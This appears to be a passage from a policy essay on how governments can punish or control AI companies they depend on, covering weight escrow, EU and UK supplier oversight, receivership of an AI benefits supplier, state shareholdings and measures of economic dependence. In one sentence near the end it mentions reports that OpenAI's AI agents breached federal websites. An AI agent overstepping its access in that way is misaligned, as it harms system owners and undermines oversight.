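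AI companies have a serious reason to refuse escrow, since it creates another copy that a spy or thief could steal. The risk would be lower if one agent held the encrypted weights and three others each held part of the key, with any two parts enough to unlock them. The ministry could also accept an older and less capable model, as long as that model could process the claims.

### Oversight of critical technology suppliers

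Financial regulators have begun to supervise some technology companies directly, because banks depend on them much as the benefit ministry depends on its supplier. In the EU they do this under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU's three financial supervisory authorities collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes these as a mixture of cloud, data centre and network companies and specialists in financial technology.

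Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on the list, but Anthropic and OpenAI are not. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They gave no date. Marc Andries, one of the directors of the oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. They could apply without waiting for the authorities to choose them, as PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* notes. They might want to because banks are more likely to trust a supplier that regulators inspect.

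The authorities planned to begin in 2026 with about 30 supervisors for all 19 companies. Each supplier has a lead overseer, who can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. The overseer can fine a supplier for obstructing an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend their use of the service. Braithwaite's complaint about drastic powers applies here too, because that order would hurt the banks the regulators are trying to protect.

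Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". On 13 July 2026 it began to oversee the first four, the cloud and technology businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Many financial firms use the same suppliers, so one failure could disrupt several firms or markets at once, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains. The regulators can gather information, assess the companies' resilience and enforce special rules. They oversee only services important to the financial system, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended designating AI companies as well as cloud providers, Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reports.

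Neither regime covers benefit systems or lets a regulator take over a supplier. They could still make a later takeover easier, because inspectors would already know which computers, contracts and staff the essential services depend on. Regulators would need the same knowledge to judge an AI company's living will.

### Proposals for AI companies

The law proposed by New Consensus would extend bank resolution to AI. A council of agency heads would designate technology companies if hospitals, banks, energy companies or the government could not easily replace their services. If a designated company became insolvent, a new agency, FDIC-Tech, would take it over, remove its managers and run it through a bridge entity. Designated companies would have to keep code in escrow and maintain plans for continuing their services. The agency could also forbid anyone from deleting model weights, even if a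 contract required it.

New Consensus argues that putting an AI company through ordinary bankruptcy would be dangerous, because a trustee who has to raise money for creditors might sell the model weights to a foreign rival and the users' personal data to a broker. In a liquidation, the service would stop.

American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models trained on illegally obtained data. New Consensus's plan would instead let FDIC-Tech keep such a model for public research and "sanitize" it. If the same exception covered the benefit system, payments could continue, but some patients' information might remain in the model, because removing what it learned from the medical files is much harder than deleting the files.

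The converted company would become a public research institute. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* similarly proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if they fail in the financial markets. The Fulcrum's *Is AI too big to fail?* more modestly suggests requiring public services to keep a way of working without AI in emergencies. The benefit ministry could employ enough clerks to pay the most urgent claims by hand, which would also give a receiver time to repair a handover that went wrong.

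### The first thirty days of a takeover

Suppose the supplier is headquartered in the ministry's country, which has a resolution law for AI companies that also covers serious offences. The supplier has defied a court order to delete the model it trained on medical files, so the court appoints a receiver on a Friday evening.

The receiver first has to stop anyone from deleting the weights or sending them abroad. An employee with the right password might do either very quickly, so the court order should reach the cloud company that stores the weights before it reaches the supplier's managers. The cloud company then blocks deletions and large transfers. Next, the receiver takes control of the encryption keys, the bank accounts and the web addresses through which customers reach the model. Changing every password at once could cut off the ministry, so the receiver's engineers begin with the managers'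 accounts and leave the automated connections unchanged until they know what each one does. If the supplier uses AI agents to write and run its software, the receiver must also find out what those agents can access and who gives them instructions.

The cloud company owns the computers and could switch them off if it feared nobody would pay. On Saturday the receiver promises to pay all bills from that day on, and the law stops the cloud company from cancelling because of the takeover.

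The security and safety teams keep their jobs and report directly to the receiver. Foreign intelligence services may try to exploit the confusion, so the people who watch for intruders are especially needed. Existing safeguards against misuse stay in place. The head of safety can switch off a dangerous service, but the receiver reviews any such decision within hours, in case someone loyal to the old owners is using it to stop the benefit payments.

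The receiver also has to decide who may instruct the models. A company can change how its model treats millions of people by editing the model's standing instructions or training it further, and whoever takes over the company acquires that power. For thirty days, the receiver could forbid both kinds of change, except for urgent repairs that two officials approve and an outside inspector can examine. The ministry could still tell the model how to process claims, but neither the minister nor the receiver could use it to search the claims for political opponents.

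By Monday the receiver needs an order of priority in case computing capacity runs short. Hospitals, emergency services and benefit payments would come first, then ordinary businesses, because their fees keep the company running, and then free users and the training of new models. But the receiver would do better to rank individual tasks than whole customers, because a hospital may be unable to wait an hour, while a benefit claim due on the 28th can wait several days.

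Money probably becomes the main difficulty in the second week. If the supplier spends more than it earns and relies on investors for the rest, they will probably stop paying once the state is in charge. The monthly figures, in millions of dollars, might look like this:

| | Before the takeover | Training paused | Training paused and a quarter of revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 400 | 400 | 300 |
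| Computers that serve customers | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Computers that train new models | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff and other costs | 100 | 100 | 130 |
| Surplus or loss | −150 | +50 | −80 |

Staff costs rise in the last column because the receiver pays 300 essential employees an extra $100,000 a month each to stay. A loss of $80 million a month comes to $720 million over the nine months the ministry needs to find a new supplier. The government would have to contribute at most that much, because the receiver can spend the company's reserves first. This is less than B, which is $1 billion, so the threat of a takeover is credible. Closing the company would cost $1.8 billion, which is more than B.

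Each month of missed payments would still cost the country $200 million, so the takeover would no longer be worthwhile if the service failed for more than about six weeks in total. On the thirtieth day, the receiver should therefore have to tell the court how reliably the payments are going out, how many engineers have left and whether the misuse of the files has stopped.

### Staff, ageing models and assets abroad

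The receiver cannot force engineers to stay, and the punishment may drive them away. AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, so a law that wipes out the shareholders could also wipe out much of the engineers' savings. New Consensus would allow competitive salaries and forbid mass layoffs, but engineers could still resign to join a rival. The law could compensate ordinary employees for their shares while giving founders and senior managers nothing.

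An AI company in receivership may also lose value faster than a bank. Frontier models depreciate within months as newer ones appear, according to Schneier on Security. Even bridge banks often lose value quickly, according to the FDIC's acting chairman, Travis Hill, whose remarks appear in FindKnowDo's *FDIC Acting Chair Details Overhaul of Bank Resolution Framework*. Hill said the agency now aims to sell a failed bank over the weekend. If the benefit supplier were sold quickly, the buyer would probably be another large AI company, because few others could run it. The government would then have fewer companies to choose from. New Consensus criticizes the sale of most of First Republic Bank's assets to JPMorgan Chase in 2023 on the same grounds.

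An ageing model matters less to the ministry, which only needs it to read claims correctly. The receiver could stop training for nine months without harming claimants, though commercial customers might leave for better models.

The savings from pausing training depend on the company's contracts. If it has promised to rent the training computers for five years whether or not it uses them, its monthly loss rises from $80 million to $280 million, and it loses about $2.5 billion over nine months. Under Title II, the FDIC can refuse to continue contracts that the failed parent company signed. An AI receiver would need a similar power, although data centre owners would probably charge more rent to cover the risk of losing a contract.

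A receiver can do much less if the weights and engineers are in another country. A government that only buys the service might gain control of a sales office and perhaps a local data centre. The EU's list of critical suppliers includes some European subsidiaries, but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Of the four companies on the British list, only Oracle's subsidiary is British. The others are Irish or from Luxembourg, and all four have American parents.

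Bank regulators are familiar with this problem because foreign authorities may keep a failed bank's local assets. For each of the largest banks, regulators from the main countries involved meet regularly to agree what they would do if it failed. European and British authorities signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on critical technology suppliers. But they would need help from the United States to take over an American AI company, and the United States might prefer to protect the company. A tested copy of the model on a domestic computer could be more useful to such countries than the legal power to put the company into receivership.

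### Taking over a company that can pay its debts

New Consensus answers the charge of expropriation by noting that the shareholders of a failed company have already lost their money. That answer does not apply to the benefit ministry's supplier, which might still be worth tens of billions of dollars. Many constitutions require the state to pay for property it takes, and if the government paid the full market price, the owners would lose almost nothing.

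A law could avoid this by removing the owners' control while letting them keep their shares. The receiver would run the company, the managers responsible would lose their jobs, and a court would fine the company. American courts have done something similar under racketeering law by appointing trustees to run corrupt trade unions. Owners would lose less than in a bank resolution, but the penalty could still deter them if the fine and any fall in share value together exceeded $600 million, the same threshold as for an ordinary fine.

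The law should also reserve takeovers for serious offences. Like the British water law, it could allow them only after a grave breach of a main duty or defiance of a final order. The supplier would first receive a fine and an order to delete the model trained on medical files, and would face a takeover only if it refused to comply. The threat of a takeover would also give it a stronger reason to pay the fine and obey the order.

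### The danger of abuse

The main objection to these powers is that a government could abuse them. A president who controlled the receiver could use the company's model to watch critics, or threaten other AI companies with a takeover unless they cooperated. Making takeovers less disruptive also makes this abuse easier, because if benefit payments continue either way, the government loses little by seizing a company just for displeasing a minister.

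Court review is the most obvious safeguard, but it is weak under Title II. The judge has one day to rule and cannot consider whether the takeover is necessary. A one-day deadline is easier to justify for a bank, which could collapse during a long hearing. A solvent AI company could survive a longer process, so the court could take several weeks to hear both sides. In the meantime, the court could order the company to preserve its model weights and admit an inspector, without giving the government control.

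A narrow trigger would also help, because insolvency is harder to invent than the breach of a vague duty. A law that covers offences should therefore require a court to find that the company committed one. New Consensus would weaken this protection by letting the president use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence. The president could assign a failing company's computing resources and intellectual property to FDIC-Tech by declaring them essential to defence, which governments can interpret broadly. Title II also requires votes by two boards, but that protects companies only if the president cannot easily replace the members.

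The third safeguard is a time limit. Title II's maximum of five years would be far too long for a company whose models become outdated within months. A limit of nine months would match the time the ministry needs to find another supplier. The receiver would then have to return the company, sell it or publicly ask the court for more time. The government could still copy the weights in the first week and keep using them after returning the company, so the law would have to forbid this and let the company's own security team trace every copy.

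## The view that the state should own part of the companies

Politicians as different as President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders want the American government to own shares in AI companies. If a government already owned enough shares in the benefit ministry's supplier, it might not need a receiver. It could vote out the chief executive who approved training on medical files, and the benefit payments would continue. The public would also receive part of the company's profits. But the government would lose money when it punished the company.

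### The stake in Intel

According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the US Commerce Department agreed in August 2025 to take up to 433 million shares in the chipmaker, about 10% of the company. In return, the department would release $8.9 billion that the government had already awarded Intel under programmes that support American chip production. It could buy another 241 million shares at $20 each if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-making business within five years.

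The Commerce Department's Intel shares are ordinary shares with votes, though OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said they would be non-voting. The department must vote as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions that mainly protect the agreement itself and Intel's relationship with the government. It has no board seat and no special right to information. If Intel's managers broke the law, the department would normally have to vote to keep the directors who had supervised them.

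The government also gave up some power over Intel. The deal removed the clawback and profit-sharing terms from an earlier $2.2 billion grant, as Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) explains. A clawback lets the government recover its money if a company breaks the grant's conditions. This punishes the company, as a fine would, without interrupting anything the government needs.

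The stake did very well as an investment at first. It was worth more than $50 billion by May 2026, when Trump said he "should have asked for more", Malay Mail (2026) reported. Intel's shares then fell almost 40% between June and August. Some Intel shareholders are challenging the deal in court, arguing that the law behind the grants did not let the government demand shares in return. Lutnick has asked the court to dismiss the case, Fortune (2026) reports. The Financial Times opinion article *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* points out that Congress has authorised only a few agencies to buy shares, and urges Congress to set clear rules for such deals.

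### Talks with OpenAI

Altman suggested a government stake in OpenAI to Trump in early 2025, according to reporting summarised in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). In June 2026 Trump told reporters that the public could become "a partner with the companies". The government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). OpenAI would donate its shares, and the returns might pay for a dividend to American households, but officials had not settled the details (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

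In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) valued that stake at $42.6 billion and a 5% stake in Anthropic at $48.25 billion. OpenAI hoped that its rivals would give similar stakes. But the talks were "very preliminary" and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). It is unclear from these reports whether the shares would carry votes or a veto.

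Anthropic and the administration denied that they had discussed a government stake in the company. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### Sanders's plan to own half

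Sanders's proposal is much larger and would be compulsory. A summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time 50% tax on the shares of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, which the companies would pay in shares to a public fund. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business.

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners could use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also called for equal representation on each company's board.

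The bill may give the public less than half of each company, because the companies would pay in newly issued shares, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 new ones, the fund would own 50 of 150, or one third. The company would have to issue 100 new shares for the fund to own half.

When Sanders released the bill's text in June 2026, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to become law in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill and Trump could veto it. Trump has said that his and Sanders's economic ideas "aren't that far apart", though he has talked about a partnership with the companies rather than a tax on them.

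### Profits and votes for the public

Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* argues that broader ownership is needed to limit inequality if AI replaces many workers. Unlike a tax on profits, shares would also give the public part of a company's profits even if it booked them in another country.

The shares may not produce much cash for years, because AI companies spend heavily on computers. Sanders's fund would have to pay out 5% of its value each year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that payout at more than $1,000 per person. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell about 5% of its shares every year. A 50% holding would shrink to about 30% in ten years, and the public would lose much of its control.

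A government can also have control without owning much of a company. A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions. U.S. Steel gave the American government one to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel, and in 2025 the Trump administration used it to stop the company from ending production at an old plant in Illinois.

A golden share in the benefit ministry's supplier could give the government one veto over training on claimants' files and another over withdrawing the service with less than nine months' notice. Using either veto would do the government almost no harm, so a threat to use it would be credible. The second veto would also keep the company from retaliating against a fine by stopping benefit payments.

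But the government cannot veto a decision it does not know about, and the supplier trained on the files in secret. The golden share would therefore have to come with a right to inspect the company's training data. If the company ignored a veto, the government would again have to choose a penalty.

### Fining a company the state owns

Suppose a government owns 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, so its shares are worth $50 billion. If a penalty cuts the company's value by a tenth, the shares lose $5 billion. The government bears this loss on top of L, the harm from losing the company's services. Its threat is now credible only if

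B ≥ L + s × D

where s is the government's share of the company and D is the fall in the company's value.

The size of the company matters as much as the size of the stake:

| Penalty | Fall in company's value (D) | Government's loss with a 5% stake | Government's loss with a 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit supplier loses its licence | $3 billion | $0.15 billion | $1.5 billion |
| A penalty cuts a $1 trillion company's value by a tenth | $100 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion |

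With a second supplier ready, L is $0.6 billion and B is $1 billion in the benefit case. A 5% stake raises the government's total loss to $0.75 billion, so the threat remains credible. It stops being credible once the stake exceeds about 13%. For the trillion-dollar company, the government's loss on even a 5% stake would exceed the whole benefit of punishing an offence of this size.

A fine is easier to impose. If the government fines the supplier $650 million and the company's value falls by the same amount, the government's 5% stake loses only $32.5 million, and the government keeps the fine. The conflict of interest becomes serious when investors expect stricter enforcement to follow and the shares fall by far more than the fine.

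A 5% stake could influence the American government more than corporation tax does, although the tax is already something like a stake in every profitable company, at 21% of profits. Lost tax revenue appears gradually in budgets that few people read, while a share price falls the same day. Politicians may also treat the price as a measure of their own success. "Do I get credit for it?" Trump asked his interviewer about the gain on Intel. In the interview published in October, he was also asked about reports that OpenAI's AI agents had breached federal websites, and warned that companies could face penalties "not going to be acceptable to them". If the government owned part of OpenAI, such a penalty would reduce the value of the government's own shares.

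A household dividend would give voters the same conflict of interest. If strict enforcement cut the value of every company in Sanders's $7 trillion fund by a tenth, the fund would lose $700 billion, and the annual payment would fall by about $100 per person. Many people might accept the smaller payment to protect medical files, but the companies could tell every household how much enforcement had reduced its payment.

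State ownership can also make a supplier harder to replace. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, argues that investors see companies without government backing as riskier, so those companies pay more to raise money. If this higher cost kept a second supplier out of the market, the ministry would again need nine months to switch, and L would rise from $0.6 billion to $1.8 billion.

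### Insurance against regulation

A company that gives the government shares may expect lenient treatment in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that a public fund could protect AI companies from regulation and competition. When OpenAI's offer became public, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour. The shares would work like one of Williamson's hostages, except that the government would not want to reduce their value.

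Giving away 5% of OpenAI would be expensive insurance against a penalty. Suppose a penalty would cut the company's value by a tenth, or about $85 billion. Giving away $42.6 billion in shares would be worthwhile only if it made the penalty about 50 percentage points less likely. The gift makes more financial sense as protection against Sanders's tax. If the tax would take half the company, the gift would be justified if it made the tax just ten percentage points less likely. OpenAI may also want the public to share its profits, as it has proposed. A government could be lenient whatever the company's motive, because its loss from enforcement would be the same.

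Lincicome, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, gives several examples of the Trump administration helping companies it partly owns. Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed Apple to make chips in Intel's factories while Apple was seeking a tariff exemption, which it later received. If the reports are right, the government used its power over Apple to benefit Intel, in which it owned shares. But none of Lincicome's examples involves a company that escaped punishment for an offence.

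*The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, from the free-market R Street Institute, cites older European cases, including Deutsche Telekom. The German government kept a large stake in the company after privatising it in 1996. Deutsche Telekom lobbied for rules that protected its copper network, and German broadband fell behind. R Street blames the government's stake, but private telephone companies also lobby for protection, and the article does not show that Deutsche Telekom received better treatment because the state owned part of it.

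Its account of Renault points to a different danger. In 2015 the French government temporarily raised its stake in the carmaker from 15% to almost 20% to defeat the board's plan to keep one vote per share. It wanted more votes so that it could influence matters such as employment. The government was hardly a lenient owner, but it was using its shares for political aims rather than to enforce the law. The same power over an AI company could let a government influence what the company's model tells millions of people. Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, warned of "corporate-government fusion" for a similar reason.

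### Separating the shareholder from the regulator

A government could reduce the conflict by giving the shares to a fund that has no part in enforcement. Norway's central bank manages the country's oil fund under rules from the finance ministry, and the fund invests only abroad, in thousands of companies. Norwegian regulators can usually punish a company without much effect on the fund. In August 2023 the data protection authority began fining Meta one million kroner a day, about $100,000, although the fund owned roughly 1% of the company. The fine was too small to matter much to the fund, so the case is only a weak test of whether the separation works.

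An American AI fund would be in a harder position, because it would hold large stakes in a few companies that American regulators oversee. The fund could gradually sell its shares and buy shares in other companies. If it spread $50 billion evenly over 1,000 companies, it would have $50 million in each, and a penalty that cut one company's value by a tenth would cost it $5 million instead of $5 billion. The public would keep an investment but give up most of its votes in AI companies and some of the gains if those companies did unusually well.

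Equal stakes in all the AI companies would also help when the government punishes only one of them. If that company's customers moved to rivals, the fund would recover part of its loss through its shares in those rivals. The fund would have no such protection against a strict law that reduced the whole industry's profits, so ministers might be less willing to propose one.

Non-voting shares keep politicians from running the company, but they also prevent the government from using votes to change the company's conduct, and the government still loses money when it enforces the law against the company. A golden share with no right to profits gives the regulator a veto and no financial reason to be lenient. A separate, diversified fund can invest for the public.

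Sanders's commission would combine the two roles. It would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency, and it would control the votes and the investments. The bill forbids using the fund to bail out AI companies, but the public would still lose its shares in any company that went bankrupt, which would make a no-bailout pledge harder to keep.

A regulator with a golden share could also abuse it, as the French government's use of its votes in Renault suggests. The company's charter could limit the veto to named decisions, such as training on public records or cutting off a public service without notice, and let the company challenge any veto in court. The charter could also bar the regulator from using the veto to influence the model's answers on political subjects.

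## How much governments depend on AI companies now

The choice among the four views depends on four questions of fact: how deeply governments depend on AI companies, whether this dependence has made them lenient, whether they can replace a supplier, and whether takeover powers work in practice. The pessimistic view is much weaker if dependence is shallow or if governments have punished companies they badly needed. The view that companies need the state just as much is stronger where the state can switch suppliers. Removing a company's owners while keeping its services running is a serious option only if receivers have done it before. State ownership creates a conflict of interest, so it is justified only if the other ways of controlling a company fail.

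Most published figures measure the size of the whole AI industry. But L, the government's loss from punishing one company, depends only on what would disappear with that company and for how long. Growth figures are the least useful for estimating L, although politicians quote them most.

### Growth and the dispute over imports

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). AI spending was one of the main reasons. Investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to the first estimate, which Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage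 points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

While he was still the White House's AI adviser, Sacks said that AI investment made up half of GDP growth and that a reversal "would risk recession", according to Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. An official who believes this has a reason to oppose any penalty that might frighten investors.

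These figures can mislead, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP measures only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a typical AI campus costs $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion spent on computing equipment and $2.6 billion on the building and its power supply. If all the computing equipment were imported, the campus would add $8.2 billion to investment but only $2.6 billion to GDP.

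Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, makes this correction for the third quarter and finds that AI investment added about as much to growth as AI-related imports subtracted. Slok's estimate is compatible with this if it counts the investment before subtracting imports. Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs Americans, so the true contribution was probably somewhat above zero.

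Imports of AI equipment do not in themselves reduce American GDP. They are subtracted only to remove foreign equipment that the investment figures had already counted, and without the data centres neither entry would exist. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, wrongly concludes, contrary to Sacks, that AI is holding back American growth, because analysts calculate that equipment imports took about 1.5 points off third-quarter growth. The report also links the surge in imports to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products that was due on 4 December, so the third quarter may have been unusual.

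All estimates of AI investment are rough because the national accounts have no category for AI. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed add together investment in information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data centre construction (Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). Their total could therefore include non-AI spending, such as a hospital's new laptops.

Some of the workers and money now going into AI would also find other uses if the boom ended. Data centre investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, but total productive investment did not rise as a share of GDP, according to McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)*. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) describes businesses that cannot find construction workers because of the boom. Baker still thinks a collapse would hurt the economy, and builders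 would need time to find other projects. In Keohane and Nye's terms, American growth is probably more sensitive to AI investment than vulnerable to losing it.

Growth also depends much more on building data centres than on using AI models. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effects on productivity so far appear small. A regulator could therefore take one company's model off the market without doing much direct harm to growth, provided that investors did not cancel their data centres in response. Goldman Sachs expects the boom's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, according to *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If firms then build less and use the models more, withdrawing a model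 will harm growth more than it would now, and stopping construction will harm it less.

### Where the 3.6% comes from

Senator Schiff cites a figure of 3.6% of the economy when he warns about AI investment. The figure probably comes from Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, which the Brookings Institution published in September 2026. In the paper, it is a projected average for 2025 to 2032 and is well above what companies spend today.

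Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that the United States will complete data centres with a total capacity of 183 gigawatts by 2032. At about $41 billion per gigawatt, they would cost some $7.5 trillion. Early spending on projects that finish after 2032 helps bring the total to about $10.3 trillion, or 3.63% of GDP a year.

Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, points out that a later version of the paper has already reduced the average to 3.2% and the total to nearly $9 trillion. Greenstein objects that the projection shows what would happen if a list of planned projects were built, when many of them may never be, and considers half of the 3.2% plausible.

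Goldman Sachs expects AI investment in the United States to reach almost $600 billion in 2026, nearly 2% of GDP and more than a tenth of business investment, according to ifeng's *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026), a Chinese report on the bank's study. If Greenstein's guess is right, investment over the whole period would average a slightly smaller share of GDP than Goldman expects for 2026.

Schiff (2026) also says in *AI Isn't Too Big to Fail* that $1 trillion was invested in AI over the past year. That is much more than Goldman's estimate, but the two figures may cover different things. Goldman counts only investment in the United States, while the largest technology companies also build data centres abroad.

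### Share prices and savings

At the end of 2025, seven technology companies (Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla) made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Nvidia alone made up more than 7%. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the index, but several companies in it had invested in them or sold them computing power.

A saver who has $100,000 in a retirement account and keeps 60% of it in a fund that follows this index has about $20,000 in the seven companies. If all seven lost half their value, the saver would lose about $10,000. If only Nvidia did, the loss would be a little over $2,000. A penalty for one company would therefore hurt savers much less than a crash of the whole sector, unless the penalty caused the crash.

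About 58% of American families owned shares in 2022, mostly through retirement accounts, but the richest 10% of households own close to 90% of all shares by value. Changes in share prices therefore affect spending mainly through wealthy people, though many more voters would notice a smaller pension. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman estimate that gains in AI shares added 0.4 percentage points to consumer spending growth over the past year. That is worth 0.25% of GDP, or roughly $80 billion. A crash could have a larger effect, because prices can fall faster than they rose.

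Pension funds can also lose money through debt. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a March policy paper, put the five largest cloud companies' investment plans for the year at about $700 billion. By September, Van Nieuwerburgh put them at over $800 billion, more than the cash the companies' operations bring in. The companies and their partners raise the rest through leases, private loans and companies set up to own a single data centre. AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* warns that a downturn could affect pension funds and life insurance policies.

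This exposure is hard to measure because many of the loans are private. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that the industry's growing use of opaque financial instruments needed stronger oversight. A regulator considering a heavy penalty cannot estimate L well without knowing who would be left with the bad debts.

### Tax, with California as the test

The American government gets less tax from AI companies' profits than the companies' size might suggest. All corporations together paid $452 billion in income tax in the 2025 fiscal year, less than 9% of federal revenue. Companies can also deduct the full price of new equipment at once, under a rule that Congress restored in 2025. At the 21% tax rate, a company that buys $30 billion of chips can reduce its tax bill for that year by $6.3 billion. Its deductions will be smaller in later years, so the boom in equipment spending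 postpones some of the tax.

Governments also collect tax from people who own shares in AI companies or are paid in them. Suppose an engineer's salary includes 1,000 shares a year, each worth $200 when the engineer receives it. A 10% income tax on those shares brings the state $20,000. If the share price halves, the state gets $10,000, even though the engineer does the same job. Revenue from capital gains tax falls even more sharply, because people who sell shares at a loss owe nothing on them.

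California depends on tax from capital gains and share-based pay more than almost any other large government. It taxes capital gains like wages, at rates up to 13.3%, and income tax provides more than half of its general revenue. The richest 1% of taxpayers pay roughly 40% of that tax. In 2025 the state's Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that share-based pay at a handful of large technology companies produced about a tenth of the income tax that employers withhold. That is very roughly 5% of the state's general revenue, not counting tax on capital gains.

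California's budget can worsen quickly when technology share prices fall. In May 2022 the governor announced a surplus of about $98 billion. By January 2023, after technology shares had fallen sharply, the state expected a shortfall of $22.5 billion, even though no large technology company had closed. An investigation that lowered share prices could have a similar but smaller effect, long before it led to any penalty.

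California's regulators seem to care about keeping AI companies in the state. In October 2025 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion into a more ordinary business, and one of the concessions he announced was OpenAI's commitment to remain in California. That commitment mainly protects jobs and tax revenue, and an attorney general from another state would have had no reason to ask for it. It is weak evidence of leniency, though, because Bonta also obtained safety commitments, and California had passed a law on the safety of advanced AI a month earlier.

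### Defence and public services

Military contracts with AI developers are small compared with the military budget. By August 2023, federal agencies had committed $675 million to AI contracts, 82% of it from the Defense Department. In July 2025, the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if it spent the full $800 million in one year, that would be about 0.1% of its budget.

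But contract sums are a poor measure of dependence. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic made a similar offer. An agency that reorganised its work around a $1 product could have a very large L. The low prices also weaken the second view a little, since a company that earns almost nothing from a government contract loses little income if it ends.

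The Pentagon opened a chatbot site, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and more than a million people had used it by February 2026. Most of them could probably do their jobs without it. An officer who uses a chatbot to draft memos could write them unaided and would mainly lose time. Losing access to a model would do much more harm where software sends it every document or image and no one is left who could do the work.

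Goodwin and Salem argue that some of the American government's most critical functions already depend on one private company that can destabilise them. Their evidence shows that many federal products include Claude, but it is less clear what would stop working without it. Amazon's Bedrock, one of their examples, sells access to models from several companies, and Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's models as well as Claude. An agency might therefore be able to keep the product and switch to another model after testing it.

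The military case is stronger. Where Palantir's platforms use Claude in operations, soldiers may have to work more slowly or with less information while engineers replace Claude with another model and test it. During a war, a delay of weeks could lead to deaths. The public cannot judge how long the replacement would take, because the details are secret.

There is little public evidence that any large civilian benefit system would stop paying if one AI company suddenly closed. The benefit ministry's predicament shows where automation could lead, but few ministries have automated that much. Governments could check their own dependence by listing how long each service would take to restore without the model. American agencies already publish lists of their AI uses, but these usually omit restoration times.

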